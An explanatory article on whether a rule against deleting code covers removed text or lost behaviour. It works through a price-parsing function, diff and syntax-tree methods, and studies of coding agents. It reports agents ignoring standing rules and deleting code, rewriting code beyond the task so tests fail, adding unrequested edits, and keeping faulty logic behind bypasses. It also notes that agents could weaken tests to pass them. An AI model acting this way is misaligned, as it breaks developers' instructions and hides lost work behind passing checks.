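# When does a code change delete code? Textual and behavioural criteria

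## How a code change is recorded and tested

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs a software project's code with little supervision. Developers give these agents written instructions, either in the request for a single task or in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Some of these instructions are deletion prohibitions, such as "do not delete code", which a developer may well write after losing working code to an excessive edit.

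"Deletes code" has two plausible readings. Under the textual criterion, a change deletes code if it removes some of the program's text. Under the behavioural criterion, a change deletes code if the program can no longer do something it did before, where "do" means roughly what a user or another program can detect. In plain cases the choice hardly matters. An agent that removes the code for exporting a report removes both the lines and the ability to export. The criteria give different answers when an agent removes duplicate code without changing what the program does, or leaves every line in place but stops some of them from running.

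Written rules seldom make clear whether the developer wants to preserve the code's text or its behaviour. Playbooks' *preserve-existing-code-rule*, a ready-made rule for agents, reads "Don't remove unrelated code or functionalities". This covers both text and behaviour but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict. A stated reason would help, but reasons are usually missing. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub and found that about a quarter (26.3%) had an instruction file for coding agents. Of those projects, 77.8% prohibited something, but 74.0% of all the directives came without a reason. The figures cover every kind of prohibition, not just those on deletion, and are approximate because language models did the labelling. Still, an agent told not to delete code will often have only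 the rule's wording to go on.

### A function that reads prices

Suppose a shop's billing program receives prices as text and has to turn them into numbers. This Python function, `parse_price`, does so in 12 lines:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    text = text.strip()
    negative = False
    if text.startswith("(") and text.endswith(")"):
        # Accounting form: "(5.00)" means minus 5.00.
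        negative = True
        text = text[1:-1]
    text = text.replace(",", "")
    value = float(text)
    if negative:
        value = -value
    return value
```

The function trims spaces from the ends of the text, checks for surrounding parentheses, removes any commas and converts what remains to a number. It turns `"5.00"` into 5.0 and `"1,200.00"` into 1200.0. Accountants often write negative amounts in parentheses, so the function turns `"(5.00)"` into -5.0. An amount in parentheses is an edge case, a rare or extreme input that needs its own handling, and seven of the function's twelve lines are there only to handle it.

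The extra work is necessary because `float`, Python's own converter, is strict. The grammar for `float` in *Built-in functions*, a page of Python's official documentation, allows digits, a sign, a decimal point, an exponent and even underscores between digits, but not commas or parentheses. Text outside this grammar raises a `ValueError`, which halts the program unless other code handles it. Rebert (2009), in *float("1,009.67") error*, answered a programmer who had run into this problem and recommended removing the commas before calling `float`, as `parse_price` does.

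### Diffs and line counts

Developers usually view a change as a diff, a record of the lines removed from and added to each file. The name comes from a program that Bell Labs developed in the early 1970s. In outline, the method finds the longest sequence of lines that the old and new versions share in the same order. It then counts old lines outside that sequence as removed and new ones as added.

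This leaves no category for an edited line. If someone rewords the comment in `parse_price`, the diff looks like this:

```diff
     if text.startswith("(") and text.endswith(")"):
-        # Accounting form: "(5.00)" means minus 5.00.
+        # Accountants write minus 5.00 as "(5.00)".
         negative = True
```

The layout is called the unified format. According to GNU, the free-software project that maintains a widely used version of diff, a space marks a line common to both files, a minus sign marks a removed line, and a plus sign marks an added one. The new comment therefore appears as one removal and one addition, although Python ignores comments and the program runs as before. A line that only moves also appears as a removal and an addition, unless the tool specifically detects moves.

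Two common ways to measure a diff are the gross count and the net count. A gross count gives the added and deleted lines as separate totals, which the version-control program Git can print. A net count subtracts the deleted lines from the added ones, which gives the change in the program's length. The reworded comment has a gross count of one deleted line and one added line, and a net count of zero.

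The net and gross counts can differ greatly in real changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems that coding agents fixed, describes a fix to the project protoactor-dotnet that added 32 lines and deleted 30 across 16 files. The net count is a gain of two lines, but the gross count of deletions is 30.

A third habit is to combine the counts of added and deleted lines into one total, which can also hide deletions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 pull requests (proposed changes) from agents with 5,081 from people, all of them accepted into their projects. It measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither group tends to have larger values and 1 when every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. People deleted more lines, with a delta of 0.45, a medium effect. The delta was 0.28 for added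 lines and 0.32 for the total, both small effects. The total alone therefore understates how much the groups differed in deletion.

The number of lines removed depends on which versions one compares. Ogenrwot and Businge totalled the lines added and removed over all the commits in a pull request, the separate steps in which its author saved the work. If one commit adds a line and a later commit removes it, that line counts in both totals, but it does not appear in a single diff between the starting point and the final version.

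### Test suites

To find out what the program does, developers run it. A test suite is a project's stored set of automatic checks, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The suite for `parse_price` has two tests:

```python
def test_plain_price():
    assert parse_price("5.00") == 5.0

def test_thousands_separator():
    assert parse_price("1,200.00") == 1200.0
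```

A test fails if the comparison is false or if the code raises an error. Neither test uses `"(5.00)"`, so a version of the function that mishandles parentheses will pass both if it gets the other two inputs right.

Tests of this kind also don't check how the text of the code changed. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to judge AI models' repairs of real faults in open-source projects. The project's developer had fixed the fault by removing an obsolete statement. A model kept the statement but made it run only under a certain condition. Both repairs passed the same tests.

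Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, recorded both removed lines and test results. They built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files asked for one coding convention while the existing code followed another, then asked agents to add a feature. In 80 runs with no guidance on whether to follow the instruction file or the code, the agent Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the instruction file 20 times. A run counted as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from existing files. The median rewrite removed 198 lines from those files, and the projects' original tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites. In one of these failures, the agent had replaced `Column`, a named set of values, with plain strings, so the tests could no longer find it.

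The other three rewrites passed. They may have preserved everything the programs did, or lost something that no test covered.

An agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests too, and a weaker test is easier to pass. As a precaution, Xu and Wu restored the original test files before running them. Zarzycki found that 4.9% of the project instruction files with rules on writing tests forbid weakening a test to make it pass.

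### Refactoring and dead code

Two routine kinds of maintenance make a ban on deleting code hard to apply, because both can remove lines from a program without changing what it does.

Refactoring is restructuring code without changing its observable behaviour, that is, the outputs, errors, stored data and other effects that a user or another program can detect. A developer might split a long function in two, rename a variable, or replace several copies of the same code with one. Developers usually work in small steps, run the test suite after each, and undo any step that makes a test fail. The term describes the developer's aim, so a refactoring can still change behaviour by mistake, sometimes in code that the tests do not cover.

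Dead code is code that can never run or whose effects are never used. *DCE-LLM* (2025), which uses language models to find dead code, calls the first type unreachable and the second unused. Its example of unreachable code is a block of Python behind a condition that is false whatever the user types. Programming tools are fairly good at spotting unused code, but unreachable code is harder to find because a tool may have to prove that a condition can never be true.

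*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022) compares how several standards for safety-critical software define "dead code". The MISRA C:2012 guidelines, for programs in the language C, use the term for operations that run but could be removed without affecting the program's behaviour, and they expressly exclude unreachable code. DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, instead defines dead code as code that cannot run or data that nothing can use. For a prohibition on deleting code, a broad sense that covers both types is more useful, because removing either leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

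### Four changes to the function

Each of the following changes starts from the 12-line `parse_price` and its two tests.

For change A, suppose a second file, for refunds, contains an identical copy of `parse_price`. An agent deletes the copy and the blank line after it, and adds one line that imports the function from the first file. The diff has 13 removed lines and 1 added line. Both files can still call `parse_price` and get the same result for every input, so the change is a refactoring.

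Change B replaces the function with a new version of the same length:

```python
def parse_price(text: str) -> float:
    # Convert a price such as "1,200.00" to a number.
    kept = []
    for character in text.strip():
        if character == ",":
            # Skip the thousands separator.
            continue
        kept.append(character)
    # Join what is left and convert it.
    digits = "".join(kept)
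    number = float(digits)
    return number
```

The new version gives the same result as the original for any text without surrounding parentheses. But it passes parentheses straight to `float`, so `"(5.00)"` now raises an error. No line of the old version is unchanged, and even the first now has type annotations for the input and output.

Change C removes nothing:

```diff
 def parse_price(text):
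+    return float(text)
     text = text.strip()
     negative = False
```

A `return` statement ends the function early. The 11 lines below it are still in the file but are now unreachable, so the function accepts only what `float` accepts.

Change D deletes `format_price`, an 8-line helper function written for a feature that was never added. Nothing in the program or the tests calls the function. The diff consists of those 8 lines.

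| Change | Gross line count | Net line count | Test suite | `"(5.00)"` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: merge two identical copies | 13 removed, 1 added | -12 | passes | -5.0 |
| B: rewrite without the accounting form | 12 removed, 12 added | 0 | passes | error |
| C: return early, keep every line | 0 removed, 1 added | +1 | fails | error |
| D: delete an uncalled helper | 8 removed, 0 added | -8 | passes | -5.0 |

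The tests catch C somewhat by luck, because it fails on the comma in `"1,200.00"` but would have passed a suite with only the `"5.00"` test. Neither the net count nor the tests flag B. The gross count for B is 12 removed lines, but it is slightly higher for A, which changes no results. A developer who watched only for a shrinking program would stop A and D, the two changes after which `"(5.00)"` still works. Only the last column shows that B and C both lost something the function could do, and someone had to think of trying that input to fill it in.

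## The case for counting removed text

Anyone can apply the textual criterion by comparing two versions of a file and checking whether the old text is still there. They do not need to run the program, know what it is for, or think of the right input to try.

### Reasons to count text

Comparing text is fast and mechanical. Glodny (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*, timed Git's four diff methods on 163,974 pairs of file versions from Git's own history, and each method averaged about a tenth of a millisecond per pair. A script can therefore check every edit an agent makes, which is useful because agents do not reliably follow written rules. *ContextCov* (2026), a proposal for turning instruction files into automatic checks, describes agents overlooking a rule, or putting finishing the task or copying nearby code ahead of it; a check on the diff works in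 both cases.

A textual rule also requires less judgement from the agent. To comply with a behavioural rule, an agent must work out whether anything still depends on the lines it wants to remove. If it wrongly concludes that nothing does, it will delete working code while trying to follow the rule.

Models misjudge how much existing code needs to change. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. In one function with a one-line fault, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks that no test required. Its repair passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. The researchers suggest that a model can treat a tiny fault as a sign that the surrounding code may be faulty too.

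Because they had planted the faults, they knew the smallest repair and could measure how far each model went beyond it. They split the code into tokens (names, operators and other small units) and calculated

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Here *C* is the faulty function, *G* the known repair and *M* the model's version. The distance *d* is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. An excess *E* of zero means that the model changed no more than the known repair did. The excess averaged 0.195 over 50 model settings. Adding an instruction about the text, to "keep as much of the original code as possible", reduced the average to 0.131 and raised the share of functions repaired by 2.3 percentage points.

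The remaining reason is that people have to read the code. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) cites data from over 250,000 developers, who spent 41 minutes a day reviewing and understanding code changes and 52 minutes writing code. Replacing familiar code gives developers more to read even if the program works as before. Some text also matters only to readers. The comment in `parse_price` explains why the function looks for parentheses, and without it a later maintainer might remove that branch as pointless.

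Measures of changed text agree well with what developers notice. Zhu, Lim and Kan had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working repairs. Where the developers reached a majority view, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. However, a large excess does not prove that a repair is bad. In a separate audit of 100 such repairs, reviewers found unnecessary changes in 82.3% of those they could classify, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

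Developers already give agents rules about the extent of a change as well as its result. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the kinds of demands developers make of coding agents. Of its 2,836 requirements, 518 limit where, how much or in what way the agent may change the project.

### What a line count measures

The textual criterion requires a definition of removed text. People usually start with a line diff, but a prohibition on deleting code that used the diff's net line count would permit any rewrite that adds at least as many lines as it removes, such as change B.

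The gross count catches B, but it depends on which lines the diff matches. In Glodny's minimal example, a file's two lines, *a* and *b*, swap places. One correct diff keeps *a* and reports *b* as deleted and added back, while another does the reverse. In larger files the totals can differ too. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) compared Git's default method, Myers, with its Histogram method on 14 Java projects. The two methods gave different results for added and deleted lines in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits, depending on the project.

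Diff methods occasionally give very different counts of removed lines. Glodny constructed a file in which moving one line from top to bottom makes the Histogram method mark all the other lines as changed, and saw similar behaviour in real commits that moved blocks of code. In Git's own history, however, Histogram produced a longer diff than necessary for only 1.7% of file pairs, and those diffs were about 5% too long on average. A developer who wants to enforce a limit on removed lines should still choose the method in advance. Git's `minimal` option is a sensible choice because the shortest diff matches the most lines and so reports the fewest removals.

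### Missing and renamed files

A coarser check looks only for missing files. It raises few false alarms because it ignores edits inside files. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a project's file list before and after each agent's run, and flagged the run if an original file was missing and the task didn't call for its removal. On tasks that asked for the body of a function, the highest rate of flagged runs among ten combinations of agent and model was 0.5%. Rates were much higher on tasks that involved deleting files or moving functions between them, ranging from 8.0% to 24.0% for two agents, smolagents and OpenHands, depending on the model.

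In the same experiment, smolagents deleted no files when it used GPT-5 to write function bodies, so every run would pass this check. Yet in 50.5% of runs it altered the function's docstring, a written description that it should have left alone. All four changes to `parse_price` would also pass, and so would a change that emptied a file without removing it.

Checking whether a file is still present has the opposite problem with renames, because the old name disappears even if the contents survive. Git stores snapshots rather than edits, so it has to infer renames. According to Git's guide to this process, it compares files that have disappeared with files that have appeared, and treats a pair as a rename if their contents are similar enough, with a default threshold of 50%.

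This threshold can hide substantial losses. Suppose a 100-line file reappears under a new name with only 60 of its lines, all of similar length. Git will normally classify it as renamed, so a list of deleted files will omit it even though 40 lines are gone. Git can also report a deletion when no text was lost. If an agent splits a file equally among three new ones, each contains about a third of the original, which is too little for a match, so Git lists the original as deleted. A higher threshold would catch the first loss but would also make more edited renames look like deletions.

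Git has a separate, optional test for files that keep their name but whose contents are almost completely replaced. The final decision depends only on how much of the old version was removed. In Git's example, a 100-line document that loses 10 lines and gains 910 is not a complete rewrite, although 91% of the result is new. If enough of the old version was removed, Git displays the change as one deletion of everything old and one insertion of everything new. Git's documentation gives inconsistent defaults for this threshold, 80% in the guide and 60% in the manual for the `diff-tree` command.

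### Moved lines

Code can also move within a file or between files that both remain. Git can show moved lines in a different colour from real additions and removals. Its simplest mode marks any line that is removed from one place and added in another. This produces false matches, because a common line such as `return value` may be removed and added for unrelated reasons. The stricter modes therefore match only blocks with at least 20 letters and digits, but they miss some real moves. If an agent moves only the line `negative = True`, which has 12, it still looks like a removal.

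*BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for moved and copied blocks within a file. By default, a block must have at least two non-blank lines because single-line matches are too often false. The paper's main example is a commit to Black, a program that formats Python code. Git's diff shows 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones, but the developer had moved a three-line block under an `if` condition and copied it under an alternative condition. In tests with known answers, BDiff identified 95.3% of individual edits correctly, but got the complete list of edits right in only 82.4% of cases.

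Even perfect move detection would show only that the lines are still in the project. The three lines in Black are still there, but after the move they run only if one of the two conditions holds.

Move detection also does not help with change A, which merged two identical copies of `parse_price`. The surviving copy already existed, so the diff contains no added lines to pair with the deleted ones. A developer who wants to protect specific text can instead use Git's `-S` search, which finds files where the number of occurrences of that text has changed. Moving the text within a file does not change that number. A search for `value = -value` would find change B, and also change A, because the refunds file no longer contains the line. It would not find change C, which leaves the line in place below an early `return`.

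### Syntax trees

A syntax tree represents code as nested parts: a function contains statements, which contain expressions. Two versions of a function can have the same tree even if their spacing and line breaks differ, so comparing trees avoids counting reformatted code as deleted. The comparison can also show which function a missing statement came from. Do and colleagues used this method to check whether agents had altered imports, variables, classes or functions they were supposed to preserve. They needed only code that would parse and did not have to run it.

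Comparing syntax trees can lose detail that matters for this purpose. Python's standard syntax tree omits comments, so a tree comparison would miss the removal of the note about the accounting form. Tree comparison also requires a parser for each language. Lu and colleagues point out that projects often mix languages, which change over time, and that this is one reason most developers still use text-based tools.

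Tools that compare whole trees can also match the wrong parts. Most match parts one to one, which fails when a developer merges duplicates. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis show a commit to Alluxio that replaced repeated code with a shared function. The tool GumTree matched one repeated fragment to the new function but another to unrelated new code. Many tools also compare only one pair of files at a time, so a function that moves to another file appears deleted. An earlier evaluation that Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite found inaccurate matches in 20% to 36% of file revisions, depending on the tool and the project.

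Their own tool recognises common kinds of refactoring and compares all the files in a commit together. A tool that recognised enough kinds of refactoring could classify change A as a merge. But it would then not count the removed text as a deletion because equivalent code exists elsewhere, which is close to the behavioural criterion. The simpler tree comparisons still count A, B and D as deletions, and none of these methods finds a deletion in C.

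### Deletions that models leave out

Textual measures can also show when a model has deleted too little. Ebrahimi and colleagues studied this problem in SWE-bench Verified by comparing the developers' patches (sets of changes) with patches from five models running in the same agent software, OpenHands: GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi-K2, Opus 4.5 and Salesforce SAGE.

A line counted as a reference deletion if the developer's patch removed it from a non-test Python file and did not add the same line back within the same function, class or module. A line that moved to a different function could therefore still count as deleted, as could an edited line, because its old wording did not reappear. A model received credit only for removing the line at the same location, not for deleting identical text elsewhere.

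Their main measure is deletion recall, the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made:

$$R_{t,m} = \frac{|G_t \cap M_{t,m}|}{|G_t|}$$

For task *t*, *G* is the set of locations that the developer deleted, and *M* is the set that model *m* deleted. If the developer deleted four lines, and the model deleted three of them and two others, recall is 3/4. The two extra deletions do not affect recall, but they lower precision, the share of the model's deletions that the developer also made, which is 3/5 here. The researchers averaged recall over tasks, so a twenty-line deletion has no more weight than a one-line deletion.

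On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, mean recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi-K2 to 71.7% for Opus 4.5. On the 57 tasks that all five failed, it ranged from 19.8% to 30.4%. Median recall on the solved tasks was 100% for every model, so on at least half of them each model removed everything that the developer had, and the shortfall in the mean comes from the rest.

Failure to find the right place explains only some of the missed deletions. In the solved tasks, the models edited the right file for more than 92% of reference deletions and the right function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%, but they removed the exact line for only 44.6% to 51.6%. The exact-line figures are lower than mean recall because every deleted line counts equally, which gives more weight to tasks with long deletions.

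The models often kept the old logic instead and added a condition or bypass around it. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this Guard-and-Go. They used a language model to classify the patches and required it to support each label with lines from the diffs. It found the pattern in 494 of 1,703 patches that passed the tests (29.0%). In the most common form, the new condition handles the case in the bug report and the old code still runs for everything else. In a rarer form, the new condition diverts the problem inputs so that the old code can never run. Neither form deletes the old code by the textual criterion, but the rarer form disables it as thoroughly as a deletion would by the behavioural criterion.

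To see how many of these patches would pass a stricter test, the researchers added a textual check to 34 tasks. Each check reads the source file, without running the program, and fails if a chosen piece of code is still there. They kept a check only if it failed on the original code and passed on the developer's version. Four newer models then attempted each task once, for a total of 136 attempts. Of these, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, but only 57 (41.9%) also passed the new check. The other 29 kept the code that the developer had removed.

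This drop does not apply to the whole benchmark. The researchers chose tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch, and left out those whose listed tests already covered the chosen deletion. They caution that the developer's patch is only one possible solution, and that a different valid repair may keep a line it removed. The check therefore measures whether a model removed particular text, not whether its repair was correct.

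### CanItDelete

To avoid that ambiguity, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 deletion-only tasks taken from real commits to popular Python and JavaScript projects. The model receives a complete file and a short request to remove something. It succeeds if all the target code is gone, the other executable code is intact, and it has made no unrelated code changes. The tasks are deliberately hard. Each requires deletions in at least three separate places, and the median task removes 34 lines.

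Of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 79.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.0%. Qwen3-30B scored lowest at 18.0%. In most failures (69.8%), the model left some of the target code behind. When GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 failed, they more often removed all of the target code but made another error, usually deleting too much.

Five of the models then received progressively more help. Telling them explicitly to delete the code, without workarounds, changed success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. When the prompt also pointed out the relevant functions or regions, success rates were 0 to 7 points higher than with the original request. Marking the exact lines to delete raised them by 6.5 to 31.5 points over the original request. Even with the lines marked, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only 80.5% of tasks. In 16.5% of tasks, it removed the marked code but also made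 some other invalid edit.

A model that gets better at deleting target code can also delete more code it should keep. In a pilot, researchers added deletion examples to the training of a small, 7-billion-parameter model. Its success on CanItDelete rose from 6.5% to 13.7%, and the share of tasks in which it left target code behind fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. But the share in which it deleted too much rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. This is one experiment on a weak model, but together with the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives developers some reason to check the boundaries of a deletion mechanically instead of trusting the agent to respect them.

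CanItDelete's scoring program treats target code as still present if a model has turned it into a comment, put it behind a condition that is always false, or placed it after an early `return`. By this standard, change C deletes nothing, although some researchers in automatic program repair count skipped code as removed.

### Commenting code out

Some developers want agents to comment code out instead of deleting it, which CanItDelete rejects. In *Commenting Code vs. Deleting Code*, a post on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user describes giving the agent a standing rule to do this. The agent kept deleting code anyway. The user estimated that this had wasted about 24 hours of development time, because it was hard to fix what the agent broke without the old code.

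The rule protects the code's text but not its behaviour. Suppose an agent follows it in `parse_price` and comments out the six lines that handle parentheses. A maintainer can still read those lines and restore them by removing the comment marks. Until someone does, `"(5.00)"` raises an error, just as it would if the agent had deleted them.

The methods described above give different results for this edit. A line diff shows six removed lines and six added ones, for a net count of zero, because adding a comment mark changes a line's text. A comparison of Python syntax trees shows the code as missing because the trees omit comments, while CanItDelete's scoring program would count it as still present. A developer who wants to enforce the Cursor user's rule with a line diff would have to ignore added comment marks, or the check would flag the agent for following the rule.

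## The case for counting lost behaviour

People keep most code for what it does when it runs. If a shop's billing program now rejects `"(5.00)"` because the code that handled it was commented out, having that code still in the file is little help to the shop. On this view, a developer who forbids deletion wants to protect a working program, and missing lines are at most a warning that something may have stopped working.

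Counting every missing line as a loss would also make refactoring impossible, because nearly every refactoring removes lines. Renaming the variable `value` to `amount` in `parse_price` replaces three of the function's twelve lines, but users would see no difference. An agent that had to keep every line could not make that edit or merge the duplicate functions in change A. It also could not repair change C, which requires deleting the stray `return`.

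### A formal criterion

Let *P* be the old program, *Q* the new one and *I* the set of permitted inputs. For an input *x*, let *O<sub>P</sub>(x)* be the set of observable results that *P* can give, and *O<sub>Q</sub>(x)* the same for *Q*. For `parse_price` each set has one member, but a program that uses random numbers or runs several tasks at once may have several possible results. The change loses behaviour if

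$$O_P(x) \not\subseteq O_Q(x) \quad \text{for some } x \in I$$

In words, there is a permitted input for which the old program could give a result that the new one no longer gives. For change B, one such input is `"(5.00)"`, for which the old version gave -5.0 and the new version can only raise an error. One input is enough to show a loss, but ruling out a loss means covering every input in *I*.

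As it stands, the formula is too broad, because it applies to any result that has gone, including results that nobody wanted. Suppose an agent rewrites `parse_price` and four results change:

| Input | Old result | New result | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"(5.00)"` | -5.0 | error | loss |
| `"(-5.00)"` | 5.0 | -5.0 | corrected bug |
| `"five"` | error with Python's message | error with a new message | different error message |
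| `"$5.00"` | error | 5.0 | addition |

All four satisfy the formula, but only the first is clearly a loss. The old function read the minus sign in `"(-5.00)"` and then reversed it, producing a positive number, probably by mistake. The new error message matters only if someone relies on the old wording. Accepting a dollar sign adds an ability but removes an error, and that would be a loss too if the shop had used the error to catch prices in the wrong currency.

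To separate these cases, let *W(x)* be the set of results worth keeping for input *x*, and count a loss only if

$$O_P(x) \cap W(x) \not\subseteq O_Q(x) \quad \text{for some } x \in I$$

*W* includes -5.0 for `"(5.00)"` but not 5.0 for `"(-5.00)"`, so the correction no longer counts as a loss.

Nobody can work out *W* from the code alone, because the code contains bugs as well as intended behaviour. The task defines part of *W*. For example, a request to fix the sign of `"(-5.00)"` removes the old result for that input from *W*, but does not permit the agent to change the result for `"(5.00)"`. Where there is no guidance, treating an old result as worth keeping is more cautious. If the agent guesses wrongly, it leaves an existing bug in place, which is usually easier to fix than a feature that has disappeared unnoticed.

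### Permitted inputs

Whether a change counts as losing behaviour can depend on the choice of *I*. If the shop's only supplier never writes amounts in parentheses, and *I* contains only what that supplier sends, then change B loses nothing. If *I* contains every text that a caller could pass, B does lose behaviour. But a version that rejected `"nan"` might then lose behaviour too, even though `"nan"`, which Python's `float` accepts as "not a number", is useless as a price. A sensible *I* for `parse_price` lies somewhere between these two sets, and a developer has to decide where.

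The input *x* has to stand for the whole situation in which the program runs, not only the arguments in brackets, because what the program does can also depend on stored data, settings, the clock and earlier calls.

Programs that do several things at once are harder still. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring*, a programmer's post on what counts as behaviour, describes code that sets `x` to 1, does some unrelated work and then copies `x` into `y`. A tidier version sets both to 1 at the start. The two versions are equivalent if nothing else is running, but if another task can set `x` to 2 during the work, only the old version can leave `y` at 2. By the first formula, the program has lost a result. The post accepts the refactoring as valid anyway, because nobody can depend on the tasks running in a particular order. In the notation above, 2 was a possible result but was not in *W*.

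### Observable effects

The definition also needs a list of the effects that count as results. AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues (2021), in *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring*, trace the usual definition of preserved behaviour to the refactoring researcher William Opdyke. Under that definition, the same inputs should produce the same outputs before and after the change. This works well for a calculation such as `parse_price`, but is less clear for a program that writes to a database, sends messages or fails halfway through.

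*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific definition for Java. Two versions of a program are equivalent if a client, meaning other code that uses the program, can run unchanged against both and get the same return values, printed output, exceptions (errors that interrupt normal execution) and externally visible changes of state. If the old version compiled and the new one does not, behaviour has changed, because no client can run the new version.

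One example comes from an automated refactoring in the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA. The original code read the first item of an array only if a condition was true. The tool moved this code into a separate method and passed the item to it, so the program now read the item before checking the condition. With an empty array and a false condition, the original printed "ok" and the new version stopped with an error. Under the client-observable definition, this difference counts as a change in behaviour.

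*Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) adds timing and synchronisation to the list. There is a good case for including time, because a payment system that answers correctly but too late has lost something its users need. But almost any edit can slightly alter a program's speed. XP123 describes a program that times its own calculation of `3 * a + 3 * b` and prints "fast" if it finishes quickly enough. Rewriting the sum as `3 * (a + b)` could change what it prints. For most programs it makes more sense to set a limit, such as an answer within one second, and count only changes that cross it.

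Whether a change loses behaviour can also depend on how closely error messages and logs are compared. Given `"(abc)"`, both the original `parse_price` and change B raise a `ValueError`. The original removes the parentheses first, so its message quotes `'abc'`, while B's quotes `'(abc)'`. The behaviour for this input is the same if only the type of error counts, but it has changed if a support tool searches the logs for the exact message.

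Some programs can also inspect themselves, a technique called reflection. A program that lists its own methods will print something different after a developer renames one. Gheyi and colleagues do not count such effects as changes in behaviour. When GPT-5.4 relied on tests that used reflection to report changes in two behaviour-preserving refactorings, they marked both answers wrong. Excluding these effects is reasonable for most code, but not for a program that loads its parts by name from a settings file, where a rename can stop a feature from working.

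### Functions that other code may call

A function can be part of a program's behaviour even if the program never calls it, because other programs might. This makes definitions designed for refactoring a poor fit for a rule against deleting code. Gheyi and colleagues told their models to ignore methods missing from either version and to compare only the public methods that both share. This avoids false alarms when a refactoring tool renames or moves a method. But if an agent deletes a public method that only outside programs call, the comparison will show no change in behaviour. A developer who uses this definition to prohibit deletion should add a list of functions that must remain available.

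Oliveira and colleagues met the same problem when they examined changes that Rope, a Python refactoring tool, made to the language-processing library TextBlob. One change deleted `WordList.upper()`, a method that returns a list of words in capitals. A Python developer who saw only the diff classified the change as preserving behaviour because nothing in the diff called the method. Two AI models classified it as changing behaviour because code outside the library could call the method, so the classification depended on which callers were considered.

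This assumption greatly affected the totals. Of 217 changes, the developer found that 64 altered behaviour. GPT-5.2 Thinking flagged the same 64 and another 133, often because the changed code might have callers or subclasses elsewhere. Oliveira and colleagues do not count the extra 133 as confirmed, and some are remote possibilities. Still, the gap between 64 and 197 suggests how much the count depends on where one draws the program's boundary. Change D is a small example of the same uncertainty. Deleting `format_price` loses nothing within the billing program, but would break any other program that imports it.

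A code change can remove behaviour even if it keeps a function's name available. In Python, a caller can name a function's inputs, as in `parse_price(text="5.00")`, so renaming the parameter `text` would make that call fail. A call can also keep working but do something different. Another of Rope's changes removed `WordList`'s own `extend` method, which converted each added string into a `Word` object. Because `WordList` was built on Python's ordinary list, calls to `extend` then used the list's method, which added plain strings. The program raised no error, although later code that needed `Word` objects might.

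### Hyrum's law

Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is the main objection to counting only the behaviour that a program's documentation promises. According to *Software Engineering at Google*, the law is roughly that if an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each observable behaviour of the system, whatever the documentation promises.

In Software Engineering Radio's *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Wright says his team edited a comment while reorganising some widely used file-handling code, and the edit moved the lines below it. Tests elsewhere at Google then failed because someone had copied an error message into a test word for word, including the line number. Adding a line to a comment in `parse_price` would likewise change the line numbers in every error report from the code below it.

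The order of items in a hash-based set, a common way of storing a collection, is another example. Programmers know they should not rely on this order, but some do, and their code breaks when a new version of the language changes it. Some languages therefore shuffle the order deliberately. Google's book points out that some code now depends on the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the order became fixed.

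Taken to its limit, Hyrum's law would leave little difference between the behavioural and textual criteria. If every effect that any possible user could detect counts, almost any edit loses some behaviour. Even change A would, because the report of an error in a refund price would now name a different file. XP123 follows this reasoning to a list of rules for perfectly safe refactoring, which forbid changing names, anything that might affect speed, code that runs concurrently, or the program's text at all. The last rule covers cases such as a website that sends JavaScript to the browser and checks that its text has not changed, where one extra space could stop the code from running. XP123 calls these limits ridiculous, and no developer could maintain a program under them.

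But the law describes what users come to depend on, not what they are entitled to, and it applies only when there are enough users. A billing program for one shop may have so few callers that an agent can read them all, whereas nobody can list every caller of a popular library. Google's book recommends weighing the value of a change against the trouble it will cause, and notes that clear promises about an interface give its owner some freedom to change the rest. The developer therefore has to choose which effects a deletion prohibition covers. Documented behaviour and known uses are a reasonable minimum, but the prohibition should cover more in a widely used library.

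### Code-removal patches

Researchers in automatic program repair say that an edit removes functionality when it takes away behaviour, whether or not it takes away text. Their systems generate many possible repairs for a faulty program and keep those that pass its tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that most of the test-passing repairs from three such systems amounted to removing functionality. They then built Kali, a system that only removes functionality.

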